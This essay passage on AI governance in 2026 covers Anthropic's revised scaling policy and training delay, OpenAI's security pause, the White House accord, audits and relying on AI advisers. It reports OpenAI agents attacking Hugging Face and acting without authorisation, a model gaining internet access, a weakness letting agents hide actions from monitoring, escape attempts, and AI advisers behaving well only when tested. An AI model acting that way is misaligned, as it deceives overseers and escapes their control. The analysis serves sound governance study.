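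In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. Someone who had pushed for the change anticipated such complaints in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published the same day as the new policy. The writer accepted that it had been easy to get the impression that the policy was a binding promise, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise it and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. Anthropic can defend the change on those grounds and still have lost some of the trust that makes its later promises useful.

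Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed the change on "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This explanation is some evidence that government decisions affect how developers treat safety. A company that wants to relax a promise has an obvious reason to blame others, but the explanation is plausible, because a rule that applied to every developer would put any one of them at less of a disadvantage for waiting.

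Anthropic kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In April it added a statement that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and by July the policy had reached version 3.4. Anyone trying to hold the company to the policy had to follow five versions in less than five months.

In November Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work wasn't ready. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. If 100 people started at once and were immediately useful, they would do about 12 person-years of work in six weeks. Some of that work would go to protecting the model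 from theft, which doesn't improve its alignment.

The protest outside Anthropic's office on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, can't have caused the delay. Tech Trenches points out that an investor document dated 26 October already mentioned a decision to delay training by more than a month. Several safety researchers had also broken with the company. Earlier criticism may have contributed to the delay, but Amodei described the delay as proactive.

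Tech Trenches also objects that no outsider saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough. But even it believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The law behind that risk was written to protect shareholders, but a law requiring similar honesty about safety might give officials information they could rely on without trusting the company.

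Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the delay was announced. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that markets reward caution. Amodei has described other delays as costly, and a much longer one might have affected the shares differently.

Whether a six-week delay will improve alignment depends on what is holding alignment back. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei has to assume that good operational practice and moderate caution are enough. If they are, extra weeks spent testing and repairing models should help, but those weeks may achieve little if alignment needs a scientific advance nobody has made. Training of the new model won't begin until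 January at the earliest, so nobody can yet compare it with what Anthropic would have built without the delay.

Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days when a model is significantly more powerful. The wait would give people time to study a model before it helped build its successor. If a developer produced a new generation every 180 days, 14 days would be about 8% of that period and 90 days would be half. Progress would slow by less than this because staff could keep using older models. Safety work would be exempt, though Tech Trenches notes that the company itself decides which work counts as safety.

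Anthropic is still working out its broader position. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

### Detecting and correcting failures

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began a broad review of what its models had been doing. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The breach seems to have led OpenAI to discover many less obvious failures.

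In September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI barred internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most a month.

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on their pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they hadn't verified this.

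Outsiders clearly helped find problems here, but it's much less clear that they affected when training resumed. OpenAI made that decision itself, three weeks before the public could read about the review. Outsiders are in a weak position if they can find a fault but can't check the repair or delay training until someone has checked it.

Most of these corrections also changed the environment around the models more than the models themselves. A more secure environment might stop an agent from escaping without making it less likely to try. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is reviewing the data and training environments from which its models learn, which is more directly about alignment. Better containment could even remove the visible failures that prompt such reviews, although a developer that recorded escape attempts would still have a warning.

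A fault is harder to correct if it goes unnoticed for longer than a model generation. Suppose a developer trains a new model every six months, using the current one to help, and takes eight months to notice a fault. By then the fault may have affected the next model, leaving the developer with two models to repair. An AI system might also affect its successors deliberately, by manipulating how they are trained or the evidence people use to assess them. In its policy, Anthropic treats this as a serious risk.

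### Who decided, and on what information

Developers made most of these decisions, using information that they had produced themselves.

| Event in 2026 | Who decided | Main information | Part played by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower promise to pause, February | Anthropic | Its view of competitors and regulation | Readers later prompted clarifications |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Its own alignment tests | Unclear |
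| Pause and restart of training, September and October | OpenAI | The September incident and its own security tests | METR and Redwood found further weaknesses |
| White House accord, September | The president and six companies | Discussions with company leaders | Auditors are due to be hired |
| Delay to the next model's training, November | Anthropic | Its own view of its security and alignment | Critics wanted more; their effect is unclear |

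Even within a company, few people may have the final say. Under Anthropic's February policy, the chief executive and one designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with other developers. In April Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

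The February policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out a lot. Reviewers must understand how safety tests can mislead, and can't have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic acknowledges that no well-established organisations do this work. If several developers wanted such reviewers at once, there might not be enough of them.

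The White House accord would give outsiders a more regular role. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies met on 3 December and agreed on dates. Each company is to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The auditors could start up to a month before the standards exist. That might work well if the auditors help improve the standards, but a company could write standards it already meets.

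The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Companies can withdraw from a voluntary accord, unlike a state law such as Illinois's on AI audits. But a legally required audit helps only if the auditor can recognise a bad safety test. A company that hires a weak auditor might comply with the accord or the law without becoming any safer.

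The Federal Trade Commission may learn more from the investigation it has opened into several AI companies. The law firm Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. A separate government task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027. Officials will still need people who can interpret what the companies give them.

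### Would engineers align systems anyway?

Perhaps engineers would align AI systems equally well whatever politicians and voters thought, since developers have commercial reasons to do so. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this view.

The objection is strongest for direct alignment and weaker when a failure harms somebody else, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had its own reasons to prevent the attack, including its reputation, but its reputation suffered only because other people found out and cared.

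Amodei's account of how Anthropic influences the industry also depends on outside judgement. In what he calls a "race to the top", companies copy each other's responsible practices to attract staff and customers. He asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This gives developers a reason to improve alignment even when no law requires it.

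The effect Amodei describes works only if the people choosing between companies can recognise a practice that makes AI safer. If they can't, a company gains as much from a practice that only looks responsible. Mowshowitz mostly likes the effect, but worries that job candidates may praise a practice to fit in, which would give other companies a false impression of its importance. So even without regulation, worse judgement among staff, customers and journalists could weaken the incentive to align systems well.

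Governance capacity also includes engineers' judgement. If engineers became worse at assessing models, their mistakes could harm alignment even if the public were indifferent.

### Informed racing and excess caution

A government could understand AI well and still race to build it. Amodei and Mowshowitz are both well informed about AI. Amodei thinks stopping its development would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. Mowshowitz considers the safety standards of leading companies, including Anthropic, woefully inadequate. Better information alone might not lead them to support the same policy.

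Better judgement about risk would not always stop a government from racing to develop AI. Suppose a government would accept up to a 10% chance of disaster to avoid coming second, and its officials think racing carries a 5% chance when the true figure is 15%. They would race by mistake, and better judgement would stop them. But if they would accept a 30% chance, they would race even knowing the true figure. Raising governance capacity would then stop them only if it also changed what they cared about.

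Governing AI well could still affect how countries race to build it. Officials who understood the technology could choose safeguards that took little time, and could better check whether another country was keeping an agreement. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Neither country would have much reason to slow down if it couldn't tell whether the other had.

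Poor judgement can also make people too cautious. Suppose the reviewers in the earlier example become worse at telling safe systems from unsafe ones, so they reject anything doubtful. They still catch 90% of the unsafe systems, but now they wrongly reject 40% of the safe ones instead of 10%. They approve 20 unsafe systems, the same number as good reviewers would, but only 480 safe ones, so society loses another 240 safe systems.

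The unsafe share of approved systems rises from 2.7% to 4%, only because fewer safe systems are approved. Alignment could suffer in practice if some of the rejected systems were better aligned than the older ones people kept using, but the main harm might be slower progress in medicine or science. Worse judgement therefore doesn't have to produce worse-aligned systems if people respond to it with enough caution, though that caution does harm in other ways.

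Rules can also be too strict because someone profits from them. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Companies could persuade an official with weak judgement to adopt a needless rule or reject a necessary one.

### Asking an AI system for advice

If people struggle to judge AI, a trustworthy AI system could advise them. It could read every test result, explain it in plain language, and point out what a developer had left out. But people would first have to judge whether the adviser was trustworthy, which is the kind of judgement they struggle to make.

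Officials could test an AI adviser by giving it safety reports that contain faults they already know about. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the adviser is unreliable. They give it five reports, each with one fault, and it finds all five. A reliable adviser would always do this. If an unreliable one would find each fault half the time, it would find all five only about 3% of the time, so the chance that this adviser is unreliable falls from 10% to about 0.3%.

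But an unreliable adviser might recognise that it was being tested and do its best work only then. It would also find all five faults, so the chance that it was unreliable would still be 10%. The result could therefore be strong evidence or none, depending on whether an unreliable adviser could recognise the test, and officials can't find that out by asking the adviser.

In its policy, Anthropic expects that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments and might be very good at deception. It recommends that developers in that situation consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

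Officials who rely on AI advice to govern AI may still be able to check that advice, because checking an adviser's work can take less skill than doing it. An official who couldn't have found a fault in a safety test may be able to confirm it once someone points it out. This helps less with faults the adviser doesn't mention. Officials could consult AI advisers from several developers, but systems trained on similar data may overlook the same things. Officials could also have human experts answer some questions without AI, then compare their answers with the AI advisers' answers.

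People who can't assess a doctor's knowledge already rely on qualifications, second opinions and professional discipline. Those safeguards depend on other doctors who can recognise bad medicine. Something similar might work for AI advisers if enough experts could still assess a model without the advisers' help. It would be much easier to set up before people depended on the advisers, while more experts were still in practice and could compare an adviser's conclusions with their own.
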